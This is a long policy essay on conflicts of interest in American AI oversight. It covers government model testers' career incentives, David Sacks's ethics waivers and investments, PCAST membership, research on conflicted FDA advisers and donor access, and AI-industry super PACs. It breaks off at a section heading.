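Nobody has published a comparable study of people who test AI models for governments, and there is no public evidence that any of them was lenient toward a future employer. Some features of the job make such leniency more likely, and others make it less likely.

Developers have good reason to hire testers who find flaws, because their own safety teams need that skill. This is the best reason to expect rigour from officials who may later work for them, and it is stronger when others hear about what a tester has found. OpenAI and Anthropic have published documents on their models that credit the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, with finding several vulnerabilities but, according to Transformer, credit CAISI with none.

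American testers have few other ways to show their skill in public. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, and a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised reports of this with two senior White House officials. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny office that still wasn't publishing its research. The developer still sees the results, so unlike outsiders, it can tell which testers are good and which are accommodating.

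Leniency would also be hard to detect. Suppose a tester has two weeks to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and the model refuses every request in the first week. A determined tester would spend the second week trying to get round the refusals, while a less determined one might stop and write up the result. If the determined tester also failed, both would report finding no serious danger. The difference might only become clear after release, if a user got round the refusals.

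Pay and the small number of employers add to the temptation. Patent examiners with two years' experience earn about $75,000 to $104,000, and those with a law degree can start at up to $160,000 as patent attorneys. The gap is probably much wider in AI, where developers pay partly in shares that can become very valuable. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) warns that companies may end up "paying repeatedly to recruit or retain the same small circle of people". Patent examiners can apply to hundreds of other law firms if they offend one. There are so few leading AI developers that a tester who offends one may lose the chance of a fifth of the best-paid jobs in the field.

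Officials could also reveal confidential information in job interviews. Axios reports that Apple is suing OpenAI, alleging that it used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from people it might hire. Apple has yet to prove this, but a government tester interviewing at an AI company could face similar questions about the government's unpublished tests, and would have a strong incentive to give an impressive answer.

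Kempf's Moody's analysts are probably the closest match to testers. Their future employers wanted skill, but a bank could also benefit from a particular rating. If testers behave the same way, most of their work will be good, and the danger will be in their reviews of the one or two companies they hope to join. They might also be harsher on those companies' rivals. A tester who hopes to work for a group that campaigns for slower releases has the opposite incentive, to make a model look more dangerous than it is.

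CAISI's findings bind nobody, so a lenient test is worth less to a developer than an inflated Moody's rating was to a bank. This should make favours less common in the United States. If Congress gave the findings legal force, the tests would protect the public better, but developers would also gain more from a friendly tester.

Better checking of officials might help more than longer bans on contact. Kalmenovitz and colleagues modeled how officials choose between public and private jobs. In their model, doubling the chance of catching a lenient official cut leniency by half, whereas extending the one-year ban to two years cut it by only 0.5 percent. But the extra checking also reduced the supply of people willing to work for the government by 4.1 percent, because a public job became less useful as a route to a lucrative private one. Such a loss would affect an office as small as CAISI more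 than most.

### Moves between testing bodies and developers

The best-documented moves are from developers into government. Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended, is CAISI's head of AI safety, according to Transformer. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, where he became chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI*, he writes that he is leaving to start a nonprofit research organization and gives family reasons for the move.

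Anthropic hired Elizabeth Kelly, CAISI's first director. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, was once a special adviser to the British prime minister (Willison, 2026, *They screwed us*). In June 2026 Graham was reportedly due to meet the Commerce Department about the export controls on Anthropic's models. His government job was in policy, so he isn't an example of a tester who joined a developer. These few cases give little evidence of how often testers join developers, and none of whether the prospect of joining one affected their work.

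People who arrive from industry might bring its assumptions with them. When Irving left DeepMind, for example, he thought most of the safety research he cared about was best done inside a developer. He now calls this "a bad take", and blames part of the narrowness of companies' safety work on "a dose of groupthink". But he changed his mind while working for the government, which suggests that such assumptions can fade. deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference in results between SEC lawyers who had come from private law firms and other SEC lawyers.

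To avoid hiring people who may later work for the industry, governments would have to do without much of the available expertise. They already find it hard to keep qualified staff in better-established fields. Lucca and colleagues found that the most educated bank regulators left soonest. Of those who started in 1988, about 88 percent stayed in regulation for at least three years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later.

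### The candidate from Anthropic

Collin Burns lost the top job at CAISI in April 2026, apparently because of his background in industry. He had been a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. The Commerce Department chose him as director but replaced him almost at once with Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term.

Accounts differ. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department selected Fall while Burns was still completing the formalities of joining. Transformer reports that the White House removed Burns four days after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that Burns was asked to resign and that he lost the job after the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic.

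The department never publicly explained the decision. An official thanked Burns and told Mitchell that the department had decided to go in a different direction, and a spokesman praised Fall's scientific leadership. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, which was then in dispute with the Pentagon. This is the most likely explanation. The objection seems to have been to Anthropic rather than to industry experience in general, since Christiano kept a senior post in the same office despite his past at OpenAI.

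There was a reasonable case for caution, because Burns would have overseen tests of his former colleagues' models and their competitors' models when Anthropic's Mythos was among the most important models to test. If he still held Anthropic shares, he would also have had a conflict of interest under section 208. But neither Mitchell nor Transformer mentions shares, and the department did not say it had considered any remedy short of replacing him.

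The episode may discourage researchers at developers from taking government jobs, since they could give up a large salary and lose the new post within a week. It may also make remaining testers who hope to rise within the government hesitate to clear a model from a company that the White House dislikes. Testers who hope to leave may hesitate to criticize a future employer.

Fall also left quickly, resigning in July after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The head of the institute that houses CAISI was to take over temporarily. In November the office still had no permanent director, and ABC News reported that its staff were answering to the White House. People the president listens to may therefore be able to pressure the testers without offering anyone a job.

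## Part-time government advisers with investments in the industry

A part-time adviser can work for the government and the industry in the same week, unlike a government tester who only hopes to join a developer. Governments accept this to get expertise that they could not hire full-time. The resulting conflict of interest lasts as long as the appointment, since almost any advice on AI may affect the value of the adviser's investments.

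The best-documented case is David Sacks, who was a White House adviser to President Trump until two months before the May 2026 phone call.

### What Sacks sold and what he kept

Trump chose Sacks as his "AI and crypto czar" in December 2024. Sacks had founded Craft Ventures, a venture capital firm with stakes in hundreds of start-ups. Senator Warren's letter of May 2025, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites reports that Trump's team scaled the job back because Sacks did not want to leave the firm or take a full-time post that required formal confirmation. He became an unpaid special government employee and planned to split his time evenly between Washington and Silicon Valley. "It's exactly what I requested", he said, according to The New York Times' *Silicon Valley’s Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends* (2025).

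Sacks and Craft sold more than $200 million in crypto assets before he started, at least $85 million of it his own, according to NBC New York's *David Sacks sold $200 million in crypto-related holdings* (2025). They sold bitcoin, other cryptocurrencies, and shares in the trading platforms Coinbase and Robinhood. Axios (2025) reported that a White House memo published that June showed he was also getting rid of stakes in large AI companies such as xAI and Meta.

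The New York Times counted 708 technology investments in his filings that he had kept, directly or through Craft, including 449 with ties to AI. The filings did not give the value of the AI and crypto stakes he kept or say when he sold the others.

Sacks says the job has cost him money because he had to sell promising investments. His spokeswoman called the conflict-of-interest story false and said that the Office of Government Ethics had decided which kinds of AI company he should divest from. Shontell (2025), in *Can there be competency without conflict in Washington?*, argued for appointing people like him. She recalled the 2018 hearing where an 84-year-old senator asked Mark Zuckerberg how Facebook made money, and asked whether readers would rather have AI policy shaped by someone like the senator or by an experienced investor. Sacks told her that Washington's think-tank experts "don't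 have a feel for how the technology industry really works".

That is a good reason to listen to investors, but a weaker reason to let one run the policy. Shontell herself wanted "radical transparency" from anyone so close to the president.

### The two waivers

Section 208, the main criminal law on financial conflicts, would have kept Sacks out of many decisions on crypto and AI. The White House gave him two waivers. White House counsel David Warrington signed the crypto waiver in March 2025, and the AI waiver appeared online in June.

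The crypto waiver covered "particular matters of general applicability", according to The Lever's *Trump Issues Ethics Waiver For His AI/Crypto Czar*. That category would include a rule for all crypto exchanges, but not a contract or legal case involving one company.

The White House argued in steps that his remaining interests met the usual test for a waiver, of being "not so substantial" as to be likely to affect his integrity:

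1. Sacks had sold, or was selling, the assets that were easiest to sell.
2. He still had stakes in private crypto companies through Craft, and his advice could change their value.
3. Those stakes made up less than 3.8 percent of his total investments.
4. A share that small was unlikely to affect his judgement.

The first three steps state facts, but the fourth is a guess about a person's motives, and it depends on how large the stake is relative to his wealth. Shontell put his fortune at an estimated $2 billion. If all of it were invested, 3.8 percent would be $76 million.

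Kathleen Clark, a government ethics expert at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). Sacks replied that the Office of Government Ethics had approved the waivers. The crypto waiver, as quoted in Warren's letter, states only that the White House had consulted the office, and Warren asked the office what it had advised. A White House spokeswoman said Sacks had stayed out of any matter that could affect his finances until he had sold the relevant asset or received a waiver.

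### How 99 percent can leave a fortune

On AI, the White House said that Sacks had completed or begun the sale of "over 99 percent" of his holdings in companies that might raise a conflict. This can be true of someone who still has a lot to gain. Take an imaginary adviser with investments of $1 billion, where all the numbers are invented:

| Holding | Before | After | Do the lawyers class it as a conflict? |
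|---|---|---|---|
| Large AI companies | $400 million | $4 million | Yes |
| 400 small software start-ups | $100 million | $100 million | No |
| Everything else, including cash from sales | $500 million | $896 million | No |

This adviser has sold 99 percent of the holdings that the lawyers class as conflicts, and the rest make up only 0.4 percent of the adviser's wealth. But the adviser still owns $104 million of companies that an industry-friendly AI policy might help. If the policy raised their value by a quarter, the adviser would gain $26 million.

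Of 449 companies in David Sacks's portfolio, his waiver labelled 11 as AI interests and the other 438 as makers of software or hardware. The New York Times found that these 438 advertised AI products or services, and that 41 companies had AI in their names. Gizmodo fairly replied that almost every technology start-up now calls itself an AI company. A firm that adds a chatbot to its accounting software may have little at stake in frontier AI policy. However, the White House conceded in the waiver that many of the software companies were likely to use AI in a material way "at some point in the future".

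Classifications also go out of date. An adviser who sold their xAI shares but kept shares in the rocket company SpaceX would have become a part-owner of a frontier developer again when SpaceX took over xAI.

Measuring a stake against a person's wealth has some merit, because a gain of $26 million would change most people's lives but not a billionaire's. Federal waiver regulations list both a holding's dollar value and its share of the person's assets as factors. But the automatic exemption for small holdings in public companies has a dollar limit, tens of thousands at most. An ordinary civil servant with $100,000 in one developer's shares could need a waiver or have to step aside, while a much richer adviser could argue that a stake hundreds of times larger is trivial. Professional investors may also care about returns for reasons besides their own wealth, such as their reputation and their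 duty to the people whose money they manage.

The case of BitGo, a crypto company, shows how hard it is to judge an adviser's actual financial stake. Sacks backed the GENIUS Act of 2025, which regulates stablecoins, a type of cryptocurrency designed to hold a steady price. BitGo works with companies that issue stablecoins, and it celebrated the law's passage. Sacks's firm, Craft, owned 7.8 percent of BitGo, worth more than $130 million at BitGo's 2023 valuation. Sacks's spokeswoman said the law contained "no specific benefit for BitGo". Much of Craft's stake presumably belongs to the firm's outside investors, and the public filings don't show how much would go to Sacks.

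### Friends as well as shares

Selling shares addresses only the adviser's own financial interest. The New York Times reports that Sacks gave technology executives remarkable access to the White House, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, whom he had not met before taking the job. Huang wanted permission to sell AI chips abroad, and Sacks argued for this inside the White House. Sacks then helped arrange a deal to send 500,000 chips, most of them Nvidia's, to the United Arab Emirates. In July 2025, the two men met Trump in the Oval Office and urged him to allow sales to China, and Trump agreed before the meeting ended.

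Sacks's spokeswoman said that none of his holdings benefited from the Emirates deal and that he had formed his views by talking to many people. Nvidia said its main contact on foreign sales was the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Sacks may simply have found Huang's argument convincing. But even with no holdings, he would still have been Huang's ally in the White House, where some officials worried that the chips would end up in China.

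Steve Bannon, one of Sacks's fiercest critics, told NPR that he had a "bigger problem" with Sacks's judgment than with his conflicts of interest. If Bannon is right, stricter ethics rules would not have changed much, because a president who wants light regulation could have chosen an adviser with the same opinions and no shares.

### The dispute over 130 days

In a September 2025 letter, Warren and seven other members of Congress asked Sacks how many days he had worked as a special government employee, who may work at most 130 days a year. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) calculated in the letter that he would have passed the limit on July 25 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. The limit matters because only this status allowed him to keep drawing pay from Craft for time he spent on government work.

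Craft had said that Sacks was splitting his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit. The White House said it counted only the days he worked as czar. However, the Office of Government Ethics counts any day on which an adviser does more than trivial government work, regardless of location. A long call about export rules from an office in San Francisco would count as a day. The members of Congress therefore asked whether Sacks had taken official meetings or answered official emails in Silicon Valley.

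Sacks left the White House on March 26, 2026, saying he had "used up" his time, according to DL News' *President Trump’s crypto czar is stepping down*. The Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against appointments like his, counts 292 business days between the inauguration and his departure. If he worked for the government on exactly 130 of them, that was about 45 percent, close to the half he had planned. But the 130-day limit applies to a period of 365 days and he had been in the job for 14 months, so 130 days in total would not have used it up. Either he was speaking loosely or he had served more than 130 days.

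A public record of the time advisers serve would show whether any had stayed too long, but advisers largely track their own time. The Revolving Door Project points out that nobody is responsible for removing an adviser who does stay too long.

Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Melanie Stansbury have proposed a bill, the SEER Act, to tighten these rules. Warren's office says that under the bill, Sacks's waivers would have needed the agreement of the Office of Government Ethics, his financial disclosures would have been public, and he would have had to stay out of more decisions on crypto and AI.

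### From the White House to the science council

Reuters reported that Sacks would remain an adviser as co-chair of PCAST, the president's science council, where he could advise on a broader range of technology than AI. The role was not entirely new to him, since Warren had addressed him as the council's chair in a March 2025 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025).

Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reported in June that Sacks was stepping back from day-to-day work, and that Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council was carrying on his agenda inside the White House. In September, Basu described Sacks as a powerful outside adviser with direct access to the president. These accounts can both be true, because someone who no longer attends the daily meetings can still make a call at the decisive moment, as Sacks did in May.

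Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found from a company filing that the president and chief operating officer of Craft, Sacks's investment firm, are two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, which campaigns against AI regulation. The filing does not show that Sacks directs the group, but senior people at the firm he founded are campaigning for a policy on which he advises the US president.

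### PCAST's members and the rules they follow

The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) named 13 members besides the two co-chairs, Sacks and Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. They include Zuckerberg and Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Larry Ellison of Oracle, the investor Marc Andreessen, and David Friedberg, who hosts a podcast with Sacks. Fortune (2026) noted that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman were not on the list. Only one member, the physicist John Martinis, came from a university. The American Institute of Physics called this a striking departure from the councils of earlier presidents. The council can have up to 24 members, and the White House said it would appoint more.

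People who join such a council for their own expertise normally serve as special government employees, so section 208 applies to their work on the council. Three features of the rules make the section less strict than it sounds.

Members can discuss broad policy regardless of what they own. If the council advised Trump to avoid regulating AI in general, Zuckerberg could take part without a waiver.

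Federal regulations allow advisory committee members to take part in decisions that affect a whole class of companies despite conflicts of interest from their outside jobs, provided that the decision would not affect their employer differently from the rest of the class. The exemption does not cover shares in the employer. Zuckerberg's Meta shares would therefore probably keep him out of a discussion about reviewing frontier models, even though his job at Meta would not.

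The White House can waive the conflict of interest created by a member's shares if it decides that the council's need for the member outweighs the risk. This test is easier to meet than the one it applied to Sacks, because it can be met even when the conflict is substantial. A president who wants the head of a frontier developer on the council can easily say that nobody else has the same experience.

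A good reason for such leniency is that a technology council would give poor advice if none of its members had built any technology. The council also holds its formal meetings in public, where others can discount what a member with a financial stake says. This works better when some members have no stake, but all but a few of this council's members have large stakes in technology companies.

### How conflicted advisers vote on drugs

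Nobody has measured how investments affect the advice that officials receive on AI. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose committees of outside experts vote in public on whether a drug is safe and effective. The agency usually follows these votes, although it does not have to. Many of the experts have worked for drug companies or own shares in them.

*Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings held by 16 committees between 2001 and 2004. In 73 percent of the meetings, at least one voting member or consultant disclosed a conflict. Overall, 28 percent of these advisers disclosed one, but only 1 percent of committee members withdrew. Of the investments disclosed, 30 percent were worth more than $25,000.

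A study of 76 advisory meetings with votes on a particular drug found a weak link between some kinds of conflict of interest and how people voted. Excluding the votes of everyone with a conflict made most of the margins less favourable to the drug, but did not change the majority at any meeting. Some of the researchers worked for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wanted stricter rules, so they had no reason to play the effect down.

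Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, used far more data, covering nearly 1,400 advisers and more than 15,000 votes between 1997 and 2011. The larger sample made it possible to separate advisers by whose money they took:

| Adviser's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with an adviser without ties |
|---|---|
| Only to the company that makes the drug | 1.49 times |
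| To that company and its competitors | 1.16 times, which may be chance |
| A seat on the advisory board of that company alone | 4.97 times |

At these odds, if an adviser without ties had a 50 percent chance of voting for the drug, an adviser with ties only to its maker would have about a 60 percent chance, and one who sat only on that maker's advisory board would have about an 83 percent chance.

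Having more ties might reduce bias because approval of one company's drug can hurt a rival that the adviser also works for, so the interests may cancel out. An adviser with many clients also depends less on any one of them. Another possible explanation is that companies all compete to hire the best experts, who have a reputation to protect. The data cannot separate these explanations or rule out that some advisers worked for a company because they already thought well of its drugs. The FDA also screens its advisers, so those with the most serious conflicts may never have voted.

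### What carries over to AI

Sacks sold his stakes in the biggest AI companies and kept small ones in hundreds of others. Pham-Kanter's result suggests that he therefore probably has little reason to favour a particular developer, at least in a decision about a single model. By the same reasoning, a chief executive on PCAST is a greater worry, because his or her fortune depends on one company, as with an expert who advises only one drug maker.

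But the May order set up a review for every frontier developer rather than choosing between companies, and an adviser's gains and losses can't cancel out if the policy affects most of their holdings in the same way. A start-up that builds its products on frontier models generally wants new models sooner. There are exceptions, such as a start-up that sells safety tests and would gain from stricter rules. Still, someone with 449 AI-related investments has a more consistent interest in the growth of the whole industry than someone with shares in one developer, who might welcome a rule that slowed its rivals.

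Lurie and colleagues' result applies less well here. Conflicted advisers did not change the outcome of drug votes because each was one of many voters, and the others had seen the same evidence. Sacks's call in May had none of these protections, since no other adviser had a vote and the officials who had written the order did not know that he was calling.

Drug committees also answer a narrow question, whether a product's benefits outweigh its risks, using trial data that the FDA's own staff have analysed. AI advisers answer questions that leave much more room for opinion, such as whether a 90-day review would let China catch up. Honest people can disagree about that, so it is harder to tell when an adviser's investments have affected their answer.

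The same reasoning applies to advisers who want strict rules. When the government reviews a model from a safety-minded developer or one of its rivals, an adviser with shares in only that developer deserves more suspicion than one with shares in all of them.

### Matt Clifford's published advice

Britain has also relied on an investor for AI policy. Matt Clifford co-founded Entrepreneur First, which invests in very young technology companies, including AI companies. He helped organize Britain's 2023 AI safety summit and set up the body that is now the AI Security Institute. In 2024 a new government asked him to write a plan for AI and the economy. *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (Clifford, 2025) made 50 recommendations, and the government backed them all. He then became the prime minister's adviser on AI opportunities but left for personal reasons after about six months.

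His conflict resembled Sacks's, since he had an interest in many small companies that stood to gain from faster growth in AI. The American rules were stricter on paper, because Britain has no equivalent of section 208 and the government had to rely on declarations of interest and its own judgement about what he should stay out of.

The important difference is that Clifford's main advice was public, so critics could respond to specific proposals. They included artists and publishers who disliked the plan's proposal to make it easier to train AI on copyrighted work. The government replied in writing to each recommendation. Clifford also wanted ministers to keep supporting the AI Security Institute, which suggests that investors do not always advise against safety work. The published plan does not cover what he told ministers privately, and his investments may have influenced that too.

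Sacks also helped write a published plan, Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and critics could respond to it as they could to Clifford's. Their objection to his role in the May order is much stronger, because he argued against the order in private.

### Official, investor or citizen

Journalists describe Sacks's role differently. In June 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026) called him a former official. Three months later, the headline of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) referred to him as a "top Trump adviser on AI". The difference matters legally. He could have been speaking in any of three capacities when he telephoned Trump in May.

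If he called as an official, section 208 probably applied, and he would have needed a waiver or holdings that the order did not directly affect. He may have had both. But the White House had addressed the crypto waiver to him as special adviser for AI and crypto, a post he had left, and it is unclear whether either of his waivers still covered him at PCAST.

If he called as an investor, he could argue for his own investments as freely as any other shareholder, without registering as a lobbyist.

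He could also have been calling as a citizen who sincerely believed that the order would help China. Part-time public officials keep some rights to speak as citizens. A PCAST physicist who calls a senator about a local school, for example, is clearly acting as a citizen.

The facts of the May call suggest that Sacks was doing official work. He was co-chair of PCAST and had attended government briefings on the order that week. An ordinary investor would not have been briefed and probably could not have reached the president three hours before the ceremony. The best counterargument is that PCAST gives advice as a group and had not asked him to make the call. But if that made the call unofficial, an adviser could avoid section 208 by keeping colleagues out of the conversation.

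It would be simpler to presume that serving advisers who contact the government about the subject of their appointment are doing official work. They could still disagree with a policy, but they would need either to be free of conflicts of interest or to hold a valid waiver. This would leave them with fewer rights than investors who never served, and they might object to that, but they also get briefings that other investors do not, and they can resign.

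Existing records might show how Sacks saw the call. If he counted May 21 as a day of government service because of the call, he regarded it as official business. If he left the day out, he either thought the call too brief to count or believed he was speaking for himself.

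## Donors and access to decision-makers

A donor can call the president without holding a government post, and ethics law restricts donors far less than it restricts part-time advisers. People who worry about donor access often conflate three claims: that donations help donors get meetings, that meetings change officials' decisions, and that donations change those decisions even without a meeting. There is good evidence for the first claim but much weaker evidence for the other two.

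### A few words in an email

Donors meet politicians more often than other people do, but this could be because donors and the politicians they meet already agree. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by using an experiment. In the summer of 2013, the liberal campaign group CREDO Action asked 191 offices in the House of Representatives for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. Everyone who planned to attend had given money to political campaigns. In its emails, the group told 64 randomly chosen offices that the attendees were donors, and told the other 127 only that they were constituents.

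| Most senior person the visitors met | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress | 2.4% | 7.8% |
| Chief of staff or above | 2.4% | 12.5% |
| Any senior staff member or above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 43.3% | 48.4% |

The word "donors" had little effect on whether an office agreed to a meeting but a large effect on who attended. The numbers are small (12.5 percent of 64 offices is eight), but a gap that wide between the groups at chief-of-staff level would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The gap for members of Congress alone is less certain.

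The emails never suggested that the visitors had donated to the legislator they wanted to meet. Kalla and Broockman therefore think that someone who gives a legislator a large cheque in person probably gets at least as much access. But an office may have taken the donor label as a sign that the group cared a lot about the bill. The experiment also covered only one group and legislators from one party.

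The study provides almost no evidence about legislators' decisions. Nine legislators signed on to the bill while it was running, in equal proportions in the two groups, and several of their offices had never answered the emails.

### What a White House meeting is worth

In *All the President's Friends* (2020), Brown and Huang studied meetings in the executive branch, which matters more for frontier models. They used White House visitor records to identify 2,401 meetings between federal officials and executives of large listed companies from 2009 to 2015. Companies that had given more to Barack Obama's campaigns were more likely to get meetings.

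Companies' share prices rose about 0.38 percent more than expected between the day before a White House meeting and ten days after it. For a company worth $20 billion, that is $76 million. The gain was 0.51 percent for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent, and 0.27 percent for the rest. Prices also rose when the White House released records of the visits, especially when the press had missed the visit.

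A company might ask for a meeting because it already expects good news, in which case its share price would have risen without the meeting. The 2016 election provides a better test, because it cut off many companies' access at once for reasons unrelated to anything they had done. In the three days after Donald Trump's victory, shares of companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.7 percent worse than those of similar companies without it. Brown and Huang allowed for donations, lobbying and government contracts, but some of the companies with access may have done worse because they were better suited to the policies Hillary Clinton would have pursued.

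Share prices reflect what investors believe about access, and investors can be wrong. Brown and Huang also compared companies that got meetings with similar ones that did not, and found that those with meetings later won more government contracts and seemed to get more favourable treatment from regulators. This is some of the best evidence that meetings change decisions, but it is not an experiment, because executives were not invited at random.

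### Do donations change votes?

Most studies of donations and legislators' votes do not show that donations buy votes. Kalla and Broockman cite a 2003 survey of research on campaign money, which found that over 75 percent of it was inconclusive or pointed the opposite way.

These weak results leave open whether donations change votes. If an AI company gives only to legislators who already oppose regulation, its money will seem to win votes that it would have had anyway. If it instead gives to undecided legislators and wins over a third of them, the recipients will still vote against the company more often than loyal allies who received nothing, so the donations will seem to have had no effect. A researcher who sees only the donations and the votes can't tell which of these is happening.

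Companies can also help a politician without giving to a campaign. Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2020), in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying*, studied grants from the charitable foundations of large American corporations. A charity with a politician on its board was more than four times as likely to get a grant as a charity of similar size and type without one. Foundations also gave more in a legislator's district when the legislator joined a committee that dealt with their company's business, and less after the legislator left Congress.

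To estimate how much corporate charity was political, the study compared it with donations from the same companies' political committees, which it assumed were entirely political. When a legislator became more relevant to a company, its political donations responded strongly (an elasticity of 0.637) and its charitable grants responded weakly (0.040). Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about 6.3 percent of corporate charity was political. That came to about $1.13 billion in 2014, or 2.5 times what corporate political committees gave to candidates. This estimate assumes that a legislator's committee seat increases the usefulness of both kinds of giving equally. If the increase is twice as large for political donations, the estimate doubles. The study measures what companies were trying to do and does not establish that politicians gave them anything in return.

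The best evidence that money can affect officials without a meeting comes from public comments on draft rules. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2018) examined federal rulemaking from 2003 to 2016. Nonprofits that had recently received a company's grant sent regulators comments that resembled the company's own. When they did, the regulator's discussion of the final rule was also closer to what the company had written. A regulator has reason to take a point more seriously when both a manufacturer and a patients' charity make it, but a regulator who doesn't know that the manufacturer funds the charity may give their agreement too much weight.

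Anyone can read the comments a charity sends to a regulator, but a company's grant to that charity is much harder to trace. Such a grant doesn't prove that the company changed the charity's position, since the two may already have agreed. A regulator can also discuss an argument at length without changing the rule. A government deciding about a frontier model should ask everyone who offers an opinion, including academics and safety groups, who pays them.

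### Two networks of political committees

AI donors have mostly given through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million for the 2026 midterm elections from AI developers, executives and investors to super PACs and to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. That total includes donors on both sides of the debate over AI rules. The Campaign Legal Center campaigns for limits on such spending.

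The larger network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). By April 2026, the network said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (Axios, 2026). Its stated aim is light regulation under a single national standard that overrides state AI laws.

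The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to a related nonprofit, Public First Action, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others made AI policy. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave Public First $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending Anthropic's money on elections. The condition has some value, but a gift for policy work can free a group's other money for campaigns.

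Both networks accept some safeguards, but they disagree most clearly over whether federal rules should replace state ones. Each also has donors with something to gain. Investors in hundreds of AI companies would save money under one light set of rules. The stricter rules Anthropic asks for would apply to both it and its competitors, but Anthropic may find them easier to meet because it already does much of what they would require.

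Voters often can't tell what the money is for. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a Leading the Future affiliate spent about $372,000 in a Texas primary on an advertisement that called the candidate Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The advertisement did not explicitly mention artificial intelligence, but Gober will know who paid for it. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) describes a complaint in May in which the Campaign Legal Center accused two of the network's committees of paying shell companies to hide how they spent their money. This is an allegation by a critic of the industry, not a finding by the election regulator.

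A third group, Innovation Council, planned to spend $100 million, all of it on Republicans. It began after Trump's allies were reportedly annoyed that AI donors were not spending all their money on his agenda, according to Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign*. Basu reports that David Sacks gave the operation his blessing. If that account is right, politicians were also putting pressure on donors. An executive who gives under such pressure may be trying to avoid harm rather than win a favour.

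### Gifts to the president's causes

Trump cannot run for president again, but donors have continued to give to committees and projects linked to him. His super PAC, MAGA Inc., raised $102 million in the second half of 2025, including $25 million from Brockman, according to Bloomberg's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026). NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging* found that Brockman's largest federal donation before autumn 2025 had been $2,700 to Hillary Clinton in 2016.

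Other AI executives gave earlier and less. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration, and Tools for Humanity, another company he co-founded, gave MAGA Inc. $5 million a week before the ceremony, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Alex Karp of the software company Palantir gave $1 million to MAGA Inc. and about as much to the inauguration.

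Trump is also raising private money for a White House ballroom that he says will cost $400 million. In October 2025 he held a private dinner at the White House for nearly 130 donors and company representatives, according to GoLocalProv's *Trump Ballroom Donors Poised to Benefit from AI Plan They Helped Shape*. The dinner gave donors access to the president, but nobody has published what they discussed.

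Outsiders may not know all the donors. Jacobin's *Dark Money Is Flowing Into Trump’s Legacy Projects* (2026) reports on a legal complaint by the Campaign Legal Center, which alleged that Meta, Palantir, Paramount Skydance and more than two dozen other corporations may have broken disclosure law over gifts to the ballroom, the future presidential library and similar projects.

NBC News' *New megadonors with major business before the government back Trump's super PAC* quotes Brockman's public explanation of his giving. He wrote that it had been "great to see" the administration's willingness to "engage directly with the AI community", and that responsible AI development requires the government to work closely with those who build it. A critic could read this as praise for access, but it could equally be the sincere view of someone who likes the president's policy, and donors have always supported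 politicians they agree with.

The money does not appear to have bought OpenAI everything it wanted. Months after Brockman's gift, Trump called off an order that OpenAI reportedly supported, and his administration later delayed the release of GPT 5.6 before approving it. Anthropic, which funded the other side of the argument, fared worse, with export controls on two of its models. But Anthropic was also in a dispute with the Pentagon and had hired many of President Biden's officials, so there is no way to tell how much the donations affected its treatment.

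### Fellows on an outsider's payroll

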